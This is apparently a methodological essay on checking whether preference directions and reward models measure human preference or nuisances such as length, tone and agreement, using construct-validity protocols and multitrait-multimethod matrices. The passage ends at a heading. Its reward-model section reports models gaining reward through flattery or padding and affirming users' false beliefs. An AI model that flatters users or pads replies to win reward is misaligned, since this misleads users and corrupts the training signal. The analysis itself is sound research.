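Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in embeddings and found both in some cases. Li and colleagues set out a fuller procedure, the Construct Validity Protocol, for measures that social scientists derive from embeddings. Before fitting anything, the researcher defines the construct, lists the likely nuisances, and collects examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Once the texts are scored, experts examine those with the highest and lowest scores to see what seems to be driving the scores.

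The next phase is to design the measure to depend less on the nuisances. Besides projection, Li and colleagues propose subtracting the score of a neutral version of the same text, which keeps the nuisances but contains as little of the construct as possible. For the score T + 0.5N, a perfect neutral version would score 0.5N, and subtracting it would leave T. For preference, this would require a useless reply with the same length, tone and format as the original, which may be difficult to write. They do not test this step in their worked example.

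The final phase reports up to five kinds of evidence:

- stability when the researcher makes small, reasonable changes to the method
- agreement with an independent measure
- discriminant evidence, together with evidence that the score adds information beyond the nuisances
- differences between groups already known to be high or low
- prediction of outcomes that the construct should affect

For the discriminant evidence, the researcher first predicts the score from the nuisances. A high R², the share of the score's variance that they explain, is a warning sign. The researcher then checks whether the score improves the prediction of human labels once the nuisances are in the model. For preference pairs, this second model could be

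P(people choose A) = σ(β(s_A − s_B) + δ(z_A − z_B))

where s is the score and z is a nuisance such as length. If β is clearly above zero, the score contains information about people's choices that length does not.

Neither regression can replace an edit. If T and N agree in 90% of texts, N explains 64% of the variance even in a perfectly valid score, one equal to T. A score equal to T + 0.5N would easily pass the second check despite depending on N, because it contains information about T that N lacks.

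The result can also depend on the choice of nuisances. Li and colleagues tried the protocol on a score for gratitude in online comments. Length and style explained only 2% of its variance, but features meant to represent topic explained 78%. They treat this as a sign that nuisances largely account for the score. But the topic features came from the words in each comment, probably including "thanks", so they may have measured gratitude itself. Adding the score still raised the AUROC for human labels from 0.966 to 0.983.

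The protocol's main contribution is to make researchers name the nuisances and report the tests together. Such reporting is rare. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers and found that 11 offered only partial evidence of discriminant validity and the other 6 offered none.

### Comparing predictions of preference and length

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that needs no edits. It checks whether a score predicts a permissible outcome, such as success at law school, better than an impermissible one, such as race. The researcher uses separate data to convert the score into the best-fitting probability of each outcome, then compares the prediction errors case by case. If the errors are significantly larger for the impermissible outcome, the score passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may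 be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from an admissions test and earlier grades. The test showed that the model predicted three measures of success better than it predicted gender, but did not show that it predicted them better than race. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 for above-median first-year grades and 0.89 for whether a student was white. The test also could not establish that a risk score used in criminal courts predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether someone was under 25.

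The comparison depends on how common each outcome is. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. A score with no information about either outcome would have an average log loss (a standard measure of error for probabilities) of about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades split at the median, so race would look easier to predict. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence that the law school model carried information about race.

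Preference pairs avoid this problem if the researcher randomizes the order of the two replies. The permissible outcome is then that people preferred the first reply, and the impermissible one is that the first reply is longer. Both occur about half the time. The researcher can predict each outcome from the difference between the replies' scores and compare the errors.

Noise in people's choices makes the test harder for a preference direction to pass. People disagree about which reply is better, which limits how well even a perfect direction can predict their choices, while a program can count length exactly. If better replies also tend to be longer, a valid direction might predict length at least as well as it predicts the choices.

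A score that partly measures a nuisance variable can also pass. When the target T and the nuisance N are uncorrelated, the score T + 0.5N has an AUROC of 1 for the target and 0.75 for the nuisance. Passing is therefore evidence that a direction doesn't mainly measure length, but measuring how much length contributes still requires changing a reply's length and rescoring it.

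## The multitrait-multimethod matrix for a preference direction

A correlation of 0.45 between a direction's scores and people's ratings is encouraging if the same scores correlate with length at 0.10, but worrying if they correlate with length at 0.55. The multitrait-multimethod matrix puts these correlations in one table so that a researcher can compare them.

Campbell and Fiske give an example in which much of the correlation between two attitudes probably came from the interview used to measure both. People's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64 in the interviews, which alone might have seemed to confirm that people have a general attitude to authority. But a checklist measured the same attitudes, and its results correlated with those of the interviews at 0.40 for the father and −0.10 for the boss.

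### The cells and the four criteria

A trait is an attribute someone wants to measure, such as preference or length, and a method is a way of measuring it. The matrix contains the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. It has four kinds of cells.

| Cell | Campbell and Fiske's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability | A preference direction and a refitted version of it |
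| Same trait, different methods | Validity | A preference direction and people's ratings |
| Different traits, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | A preference direction and a length direction |
| Different traits, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A preference direction and a count of tokens |

Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to the validity correlations:

1. They should be well above zero.
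2. Each should be higher than the correlations of its two measures with other traits measured by the other method.
3. Each should be higher than the correlations of its two measures with other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Meeting criterion 1 is convergent evidence, and meeting the others is discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed criterion 2, which may seem too obvious to need stating, and that most failed criterion 3. Some of the best results they found came from ratings of trainee clinical psychologists by staff, teammates and the trainees themselves. Ratings of assertiveness from the three sources correlated at 0.46 to 0.71 and met criteria 2 and 3. Ratings of "unshakable poise" correlated at only 0.14 to 0.22.

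### Single replies or differences between replies

Before filling in the matrix, a researcher must choose whether to compute the correlations across single replies to many prompts or across differences between two replies to the same prompt. Differences are the better choice for a direction fitted to preference pairs, because the pairs contain no comparisons between prompts.

The correlation between a direction's scores and token counts can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed across single replies or within prompts. Suppose half the variance in each measure lies between prompts and half within them. The correlation across single replies is then the average of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations. If the direction gives high scores to topics that attract long answers, the between-prompt correlation might be 0.8 while the within-prompt correlation is only 0.2. The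 correlation across single replies would be 0.5, which greatly overstates how much length affects the comparison of two replies to the same prompt.

If the researcher always subtracts the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score, the correlation formula removes the average difference, which is most of what a preference score should detect. For example, if a direction scored every chosen reply exactly one point above the rejected one, the differences would have no variance to correlate. Randomising the order of subtraction avoids this.

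Reliability also has to refer to differences, which are usually noisier than single scores. If the two replies' scores have equal variance and correlate at r_AB, and a single score has reliability r_xx, the reliability of the difference is

(r_xx − r_AB) / (1 − r_AB)

If single-reply ratings have a reliability of 0.85 and the ratings of two replies correlate at 0.5, the difference between the two ratings has a reliability of only 0.70.

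### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 1,000 pairs of replies to household questions and measures three traits: preference, length and sentiment (how positive the reply sounds). Method A projects each reply onto a separate direction for each trait. Method B uses an outside measure of each trait: new people's ratings of how much they prefer each reply, a token count, and other people's ratings of sentiment. All correlations are computed on the differences between the two replies in each pair.

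| | A: preference | A: length | A: sentiment | B: preference | B: length | B: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: preference direction | (0.92) | | | | | |
| A: length direction | 0.60 | (0.97) | | | | |
| A: sentiment direction | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.94) | | | |
| B: rated preference | **0.45** | 0.22 | 0.28 | (0.70) | | |
| B: token count | 0.55 | **0.90** | 0.12 | 0.25 | (0.99) | |
| B: rated sentiment | 0.42 | 0.10 | **0.75** | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.85) |

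Reliabilities are in brackets and validity correlations are in bold. The reliability of the token count is slightly below 1 because tokenizers split the same text differently.

All three validity correlations are well above zero, so all three traits meet criterion 1. A study that checked only this criterion would report that the preference direction agrees moderately with human ratings.

Preference fails criterion 2 because the preference direction correlates more strongly with token count (0.55) than with rated preference (0.45). Its correlation with rated sentiment is 0.42, slightly below its correlation with rated preference. The length and sentiment directions pass easily, since their validity correlations of 0.90 and 0.75 are well above the correlations between different traits in the lower left block.

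Preference also fails criterion 3, because the preference direction correlates less with people's preference ratings (0.45) than with the length direction (0.60) or the sentiment direction (0.50). Rated preference passes, since its correlations with token count (0.25) and rated sentiment (0.30) are both below 0.45. Length and sentiment pass both as directions and as measured by token count and sentiment ratings.

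The result for criterion 4 is mixed. Length and sentiment are always the least correlated pair of traits. But the preference direction is more correlated with length than with sentiment, and the reverse is true of people's ratings. This holds whether length and sentiment are measured with directions or with outside measures, so the discrepancy comes from how preference was measured.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe an index for this criterion, the correlation between the trait correlations found with one method and those found with the other. Here the index would be high, at 0.88, but with three traits it compares only three pairs of correlations, and it does not reflect the change in their order.

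Noise in the ratings makes these comparisons unfair to preference, because a token count contains almost no random error. Correcting for attenuation gives

preference direction and rated preference: 0.45 / √(0.92 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

preference direction and token count: 0.55 / √(0.92 × 0.99) ≈ 0.58

The direction therefore correlates about as strongly with length as with preference. Some correlation with length is legitimate, since the raters somewhat preferred longer replies, and their ratings correlate with token count at 0.30 after the same correction. A direction that measured their preference perfectly would have corrected correlations of 1.00 with the ratings and 0.30 with token count, whereas this direction's are 0.56 and 0.58.

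Token count and rated sentiment together explain 44% of the variance in the direction's scores, but only 14% of the variance in people's ratings, or about 20% with the raters' random error removed. The direction's scores still correlate at 0.30 with the ratings when token count and rated sentiment are held constant, so the direction contains other information about preference. The researcher can claim that the score predicts people's ratings, but not that it measures preference as distinct from length.

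If the differences are normally distributed, a study would need about 770 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as that between 0.45 and 0.55 at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 pairs, the gap has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 pairs, the standard error is 0.06, and the gap could be due to chance. The near-tie after correction is much harder to resolve because the reliabilities are also estimates.

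### Method variance

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a trait-method unit, because its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. They detect method variance by comparing two correlations between the same two traits. If the correlation is higher when one method measures both traits than when different methods do, and the measures are similarly reliable, the excess is a sign of method variance. In a rat study they discuss, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both drives, about as high as the reliabilities of the two measures (0.83 and 0.92). When an obstruction box measured one drive and the wheel measured the other, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.35.

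The worked example has little method variance of this kind. The length and sentiment directions correlate at 0.20, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 when the two traits are measured by different methods, so projection may add a little to the correlation. The preference and length directions correlate at 0.60. This falls only to 0.55 when a token count replaces the length direction, but to 0.22 when people's ratings replace the preference direction. The main problem is therefore that this preference direction tracks real differences in length, which a better length direction would not solve.

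Outside measures can share method variance too. People who like a reply may rate everything about it favourably, a tendency called the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite an early finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. In another study they discuss, observers rated how popular people were and, in the same task, how much those people liked others. The two ratings correlated at 0.84 in one situation and 0.73 in another. When the two measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. The researcher in the worked example therefore had different people rate preference and sentiment.

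If the two methods are not fully independent, all the correlations between them may be too high, including the validity correlations. This would be likely if a language model replaced the human raters. Campbell and Fiske argue that the matrix is still useful in this case, because a researcher can check how far the validity correlations exceed the others in the same block. Higher validity correlations are evidence of relative validity, meaning that the measures share something specific to the trait beyond what the methods share.

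The distinction between trait and method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with three of the five parts of a social intelligence test, which measured memory, comprehension and vocabulary using social material. These parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than with parts of an ordinary intelligence test, so there was no evidence of a separate social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske then treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and the type of material as the method. With this arrangement, the same correlations provided some evidence for comprehension and vocabulary, but not for memory. For this reason, Marsh and colleagues recommend analysing both sides of the matrix in the same way.

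### Why the cosine between directions is not enough

The matrix uses the correlation between two directions' scores. Researchers often compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them instead, which they can compute without any replies, but the cosine and the correlation can be very different. A small cosine between a preference direction and a length direction is therefore not enough to serve as discriminant evidence.

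Let w₁ and w₂ be the directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance of the scores is then w₁ᵀΣw₂, and their variances are w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂. The two quantities are therefore

cosine = w₁ᵀw₂ / √(w₁ᵀw₁ · w₂ᵀw₂)

score correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

They are equal for every pair of directions only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the activation's coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. When the multitrait-multimethod matrix uses differences between replies, Σ must be the covariance of the activation differences.

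The earlier example, in which quality and length were uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4, shows how much the cosine and the score correlation can differ. The table compares each direction with the pure length direction, (0, 1).

| Direction (quality, length) | Cosine with length | Score correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (0.78, 0.62) | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant (0.98, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
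| Quality alone (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Length varies more than quality, so even a small weight on it has a large effect on the scores. Suppose better replies tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5. The quality and length directions are still perpendicular, but scores along the two directions correlate at 0.5. Similarly, projecting a length direction out of a preference direction makes their cosine zero but can leave their scores correlated.

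A researcher could instead subtract just enough of the length direction, p, to make the scores uncorrelated in a particular dataset:

w′ = w − (wᵀΣp / pᵀΣp) p

But a correlation of zero with length may be the wrong target. In the worked example, people preferred longer replies to some extent, so a score unrelated to length would not match their preference. The correction would also stop working on replies with a different covariance.

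The activation covariance may also be a source of method variance. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but if one component carries most of the variance in the activations, their scores will usually be strongly correlated, either positively or negatively. Directions for unrelated traits can then appear related simply because their scores are computed from the same activations.

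### Factor models

Comparing correlations by eye gives no overall estimate of how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the method. Factor models try to provide one. For trait t and method m, a standard model is

x_tm = a_tm T_t + b_tm M_m + e_tm

Here x_tm is the observed score, T_t is the trait, M_m is a method factor that affects every score from that method, and e_tm is random error. The weights a_tm and b_tm are called loadings. If the trait and method factors are independent and all scores and factors have a variance of 1, then a_tm² is the share of the score's variance due to the trait and b_tm² is the share due to the method. For a preference direction with a trait loading of 0.6 and a method loading of 0.5, 36% of the variance in scores would be due to preference, 25% to the method, and 39% to error.

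Such estimates depend on how different the methods are. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. In an approximate analysis, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the question for about 21% and the subject matter for about 11%. The general factor could have been practical ability or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both forms used that format. Similarly, a general factor behind preference and sentiment scores could be real quality or a halo effect.

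The worked example is too small to fit the standard model because its six measures provide only 21 numbers (15 correlations and 6 variances). The model has 22 unknowns: 12 loadings, 6 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 1 between methods. Adding a third method would provide 45 numbers for 33 unknowns.

Even with enough numbers, the model often fails to converge or gives impossible results, such as a negative variance. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey found that it converged to a proper solution for only 24% of 255 matrices constructed from real data and 22% of 180 from simulated data. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports problems with all but one of 18 published matrices. Marsh and colleagues note failures even in simulated data designed to fit the model, so a larger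 sample is not a complete remedy.

Simpler models are easier to fit but make stronger assumptions. Some assume the methods are uncorrelated, and some leave out one method factor. The correlated uniqueness model has no method factors but lets the errors of scores from the same method correlate. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions with it for 99% of the real-data matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods have nothing in common apart from the traits. Conway, Lievens and colleagues found substantial bias in its estimates when the methods were strongly correlated and had large effects on the scores. Both conditions could easily hold if the outside measure were a language model's ratings.

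Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the original criteria. They measure every combination of trait and method with several indicators, use a factor model to estimate the correlations without random error, and test each criterion statistically. For example, they test whether the average validity correlation is higher than the average correlation between different traits measured by different methods. Their illustration uses 18,047 students and 25 combinations of trait and school subject. A study of preference directions could be much smaller, but it would need several indicators for each trait-method combination, such as directions fitted on separate samples of pairs and ratings from separate groups of people.

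### Matrices for language models

Researchers have applied the method to language models' descriptions of themselves and to profiles of users, but not to people's preferences between replies. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five personality traits. They varied the biography and instructions in the prompt to obtain 1,250 sets of answers from each model, then correlated the trait scores from the two questionnaires across these sets. They considered discriminant validity adequate if same-trait correlations exceeded correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

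The evidence was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. Contreras later put the same-trait correlations at about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest instruction-tuned models. But for both questionnaires, the model read the same biography and then rated statements about itself on a five-point scale. The methods were therefore quite similar, so high agreement between them is better evidence of reliability than of validity. The models tested are also now several generations old.

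Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, developed a questionnaire that measures five traits in behaviour typical of language models: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras correlated these with the five human personality traits across 25 models and called the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The largest of the 25 correlations, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53. None was significant after correction for multiple tests, which required a correlation of about 0.59 with only 25 models, so the matrix could not rule out moderate relationships. The matrix also has no validity diagonal, because the two questionnaires measure different traits with the same kind of question.

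A better test in the same study compares three ways of measuring the five new traits. The models described themselves, 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, and three language models rated the replies too.

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
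| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The questionnaire's internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every trait, yet self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the ratings explains little of this low agreement, since four of the five correlations stayed between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for attenuation. Contreras also changed the form of the questions, from statements to multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviour, and the two sets of scores correlated at −0.07 on average.

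The results for responsiveness, which covers much of what makes an assistant seem helpful, give reason for caution about automated judges. A researcher who compared self-descriptions only with the model judges' ratings would have found a correlation of 0.53 and might not have gone on to check people's ratings. The judges also relied more on length than people did. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's.

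### High agreement within posts, low agreement across them

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) produced a matrix whose results look contradictory. They used two methods to score 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. One method extracted features from each post by looking up words in dictionaries, and the other used GPT-4o to find patterns in the text. In both cases, GPT-4o then used the extracted features to answer the questionnaires as if it were the post's author.

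Across posts, the two methods' scores for the same scale correlated at 0.06 on average, and correlations between different scales were similarly low. Within each post, however, the 26 scores from one method correlated with the 26 from the other at 0.71 on average. Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same constructs but are calibrated differently.

A likelier explanation than calibration is that nearly all posts have a similar profile. The formula for the within-post correlation uses unstandardised scores, so the scales still have different ranges and averages. Five of the six example profiles in the paper have scores of 4.0 to 6.0 for valuing self-direction but 1.0 to 1.5 for ethical risk-taking. If two methods both reproduced this pattern, their scores would correlate within each post, even if they gave completely different results for how one post differs from another.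 Calibration is not a convincing explanation, because changing the zero point or units of a scale does not affect a correlation across posts.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose each score is the average for that scale plus a deviation for that post. Suppose also that both methods have the same averages, but that their deviations are unrelated. The expected within-post correlation is then roughly

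V_scales / (V_scales + V_posts)

where V_scales is the variance of the 26 averages and V_posts is the variance of the deviations. This equals 0.71 if V_scales is about 2.4 times V_posts. To test the explanation, a researcher could correlate one post's profile from the dictionary method with a different post's profile from the GPT-4o method. If the result were still about 0.71, the agreement would contain no information about individual posts.

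The two methods share some information. For example, both gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in forums about suicide and depression than to posts in a general forum. But a correlation of 0.06 is very weak convergent evidence, especially since GPT-4o answered the questionnaires for both methods.

The same mistake would be easy to make with replies. If two methods both record a reply's length as a few hundred tokens and rate preference and sentiment from 1 to 5, one method's three scores for that reply will correlate almost perfectly with the other's, whatever the ratings are, because the length is so much larger than the ratings. The correlations in the matrix have to be computed across replies or pairs, one trait at a time.

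A table of traits and methods also needs to include different traits measured by the same method. Otherwise, a researcher cannot tell whether two scores differ because of the trait or because of the method. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) arranges nine measures of language model behaviour under headings such as instability, alignment and coverage, and lists a method for each, such as paraphrasing a prompt to measure instability. But no method in its table measures more than one of these traits.

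## Length, style and sentiment in preference data and reward directions

Length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user are the nuisance variables a preference direction is most likely to reflect, because people already tend to prefer some of them. Much of the evidence comes from reward models and shows what a score can learn from preference pairs, but a direction in another model may reflect these variables more or less strongly.

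### Length

People choose the longer of two replies slightly more often than the shorter one. Always picking the longer reply matched 51.8% of the human choices in Kirin's HH-RLHF test data, and the preference for length is stronger in some other datasets. Lamparth and colleagues' survey of the published evidence cites Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model pick replies by a rule that favoured length. The rule applied to more than 96% of pairs and matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' replies, and 57.7% in PRISM.

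A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with a feature that only weakly predicts people's choices. Suppose longer replies win 57% of the time and nothing else in the text predicts the winner. The best-fitting reward then depends on length alone, so it could correlate with length at nearly 1 while ranking only 57% of pairs correctly. Singhal and colleagues (2024), whose results Lamparth and colleagues report, found a milder case in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions. Their reward model agreed with people on 61.5% of the pairs, but its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

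*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that reward may depend on length partly because annotators unconsciously treat longer replies as better or more complete. To reduce this dependence, the paper adds a penalty during reward model training, and larger penalties led the models to rank shorter replies higher. This shows that the penalty changed how reward depends on length, but it doesn't show that the new ranking was closer to what people prefer.

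Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the relation between length and reward is also nonlinear. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount per token and fits short replies would therefore subtract too much from long ones. Zhao and colleagues instead train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the curve, and build that curve into the reward model's training.

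### Formatting, tone and agreement with the user

Formatting probably influences human choices less than length does, since one analysis of crowdsourced votes found length to be a dominant style factor. Formatting can still have a large effect on rewards. On RM-Bench, the top-ranked reward model was 89.0% accurate when the better answer had the more favourable style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6%, below chance, when the worse answer had the more favourable style. Lamparth and colleagues cite these figures, which compare reward scores with answer quality and do not measure new human choices. The benchmark's style changes combine length with formatting, so the figures do not isolate the effect of either.

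Few people would predict some effects of style. An independent audit of a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tested 17 attributes by rewriting replies without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 attributes that a language model judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from an official. A researcher who checked only length, bullet points and politeness would have missed both.

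Tone matters partly because readers use it to judge whether a reply is right. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that annotators penalise expressions of uncertainty and overlook more factual errors in assertive text. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models also gave a higher score to an otherwise identical reply when it ended with a higher stated confidence. Preference labels may therefore favour confident wrong answers over hedged correct ones, and a direction fitted to those labels could too.

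Agreement with the user appears to strongly influence human choices. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that whether a reply matches the user's beliefs is one of the most predictive features of human preference. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred replies in several preference datasets were significantly more validating than the rejected ones. As with friendliness, whether agreement counts as a nuisance variable depends on how the researcher defines the construct.

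These attributes also vary together. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on warmer conversations, without preference training. The models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often, and their replies shrank from 877 to 734 characters on average. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A score that is higher for shorter replies may therefore also be higher for replies that endorse the user's behaviour, at least for requests like these.

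Beigi and colleagues (2026) studied replies that gained reward through flattery or padding. The two kinds of reply occupied nearly the same region of the reward model's representation space, and a detector trained on either kind also recognised the other. A "length direction" fitted to that model could therefore easily capture flattery as well as length.

### Length as a confound and as part of preference

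Some corrections treat all dependence of reward on length as an error. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts from each reply's score the average for its length. This is right only if the true reward is unrelated to length. But many long replies may be long because they contain more of what the reader wanted, and Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the correlation between reward and length to useful information.

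The wine-stain example shows why both sides can be right. A warning about bleach and a repeated instruction might each add 20 words, but only the warning helps. If the construct is how useful people find a reply after reading it carefully, the warning should raise the score and the repetition should not. If the construct is which reply hurried annotators pick, both may raise the score, because a habit of picking longer replies is part of what the researcher set out to measure.

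A simple model shows what goes wrong when a correction treats both kinds of length alike. Suppose the difference in length between two replies is

ℓ = c + d

where c is the difference in useful content and d is the difference in padding. The two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and people always choose the reply with more useful content. A score equal to c measures their preference perfectly, yet it correlates with length at 0.71. The best linear prediction of c from length is ℓ/2, and subtracting it leaves

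c − (c + d)/2 = (c − d)/2

This corrected score is uncorrelated with length but now penalises padding as strongly as it rewards content. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. It misranks a third of the pairs in which people preferred the longer reply and none of those in which they preferred the shorter one.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind in real reward models and tested two existing corrections. One balances the training data so that longer replies don't win more often than shorter ones, and the other trains separate reward heads for length and quality. Lamparth and colleagues report that both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply.

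The doubling does not settle the dispute, because any correction that gives length less weight will tend to make more errors on such prompts and fewer where people chose the shorter reply. The loss of overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful. Balancing the data lowered accuracy on WebGPT by 3.2 percentage points. A language model trained with the balanced reward wrote replies averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before that training, and GPT-4o judged them better than the uncorrected model's replies in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%.

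However, if annotators chose some replies merely because they were longer, a reward that ignored padding would predict their labels less accurately but measure considered preference better. GPT-4o may also be biased towards longer replies. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too, since Singhal and colleagues applied the same correction to WebGPT and saw accuracy fall by 8.9 points, to 52.6%. The results are good evidence against removing all dependence on length, but they do not show how much of it to keep.

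Bu and colleagues propose an adaptive correction meant to reduce verbosity without losing accuracy. Kim, Oh and Lee address the same problem in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* by generating pairs of replies that separate content quality from verbosity. To validate a preference direction, a researcher could add 20 words of new advice to one copy of each reply and 20 words of repetition to another, then ask new people to compare the two copies. Both copies would be the same length, so a score that measured only length would be the same for both.

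An answer can be rated more complete but worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to meet a list of scoring criteria, most of which rewarded including some item. Language model judges rated the trained model's replies 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run and relies on model judges' ratings, but it shows why completeness should not be used as a proxy for preference.

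### Six concepts and one reward head

A reward head is a direction, so a researcher can compare it with directions for length or tone in the same model. *reward-lens* does this for two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork" below) and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, the library averages the activation differences between texts with more and less of the concept and scales the result to unit norm. It then computes the cosine between this concept direction and the reward head. It also adds multiples of the concept direction, from −2 to 2, to the activation and records the steering slope, which is the change in reward per unit added.

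| Concept | Cosine with Skywork's reward head | Steering slope | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

It would be easy to read the table as evidence that Skywork rewards verbosity more than helpfulness, and that steering confirms it. Neither conclusion is safe. The slopes are about 2.9 times the cosines in every row, which is what happens when the steering vector goes in at the last layer. That is the library's default, and after that layer only a normalisation step and the linear reward head remain. Ignoring the normalisation, adding α times a concept direction v to the activation h changes the reward by

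w · (h + αv) − w · h = α(w · v) = α‖w‖ cos(w, v)

because v has length 1. The slope is therefore the cosine multiplied by ‖w‖, the length of the reward head's weight vector. Normalisation rescales the activation before the head reads it, which changes the multiplier and could explain the small differences between rows. The slopes are almost a restatement of the cosines and add very little evidence.

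The same equation explains the straight lines, because any vector, including a random one, would give a nearly straight line if a researcher added a small amount of it just before a linear head. The linear response to steering is therefore weaker evidence than *reward-lens* suggests that the model represents agreement as a direction. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a more informative test, because the later layers could then amplify, suppress or transform it.

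ArmoRM, by contrast, combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction, and the library uses the average of the 19 instead. The cosines between this average and the concepts range from −0.052 to 0.080, and the ratio of slope to cosine varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. The ratio is nearly constant in Skywork because its head is simpler.

Two random directions in Skywork's 4,096-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so its cosines are much too large to be chance. But they are also suspiciously similar. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so a reward head that scores one higher should tend to score the other lower, yet both cosines are positive and they differ by only 0.016. The texts with more of each concept may also have shared something else, such as fuller or more polished wording. If so, all six directions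 would partly measure the same thing, and the difference between 0.323 for verbosity and 0.290 for helpfulness would mean little. Even if the directions were distinct, their cosines would not show how closely the reward follows length across real replies, because a cosine between directions is not a correlation between scores.

The library's tests on edited text give the opposite result. They compare the rewards for two versions of a reply that differ in one attribute and report Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means that the reward model gives a higher reward, on average, to the version with more of the attribute.

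| Attribute | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Flattering agreement | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

Skywork's reward head has positive cosines with verbosity, confidence and agreement, but its reward fell when the edits increased length, confidence or flattery. *reward-lens* suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, which may be true, but two pairs are too few to establish it. With so few pairs, a very large d mainly means that the differences happened to be nearly equal. A fifth test, for repetition, used one pair and gave an infinite d. The library's documentation recommends at least 30 pairs per attribute.

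### Attribution and patching

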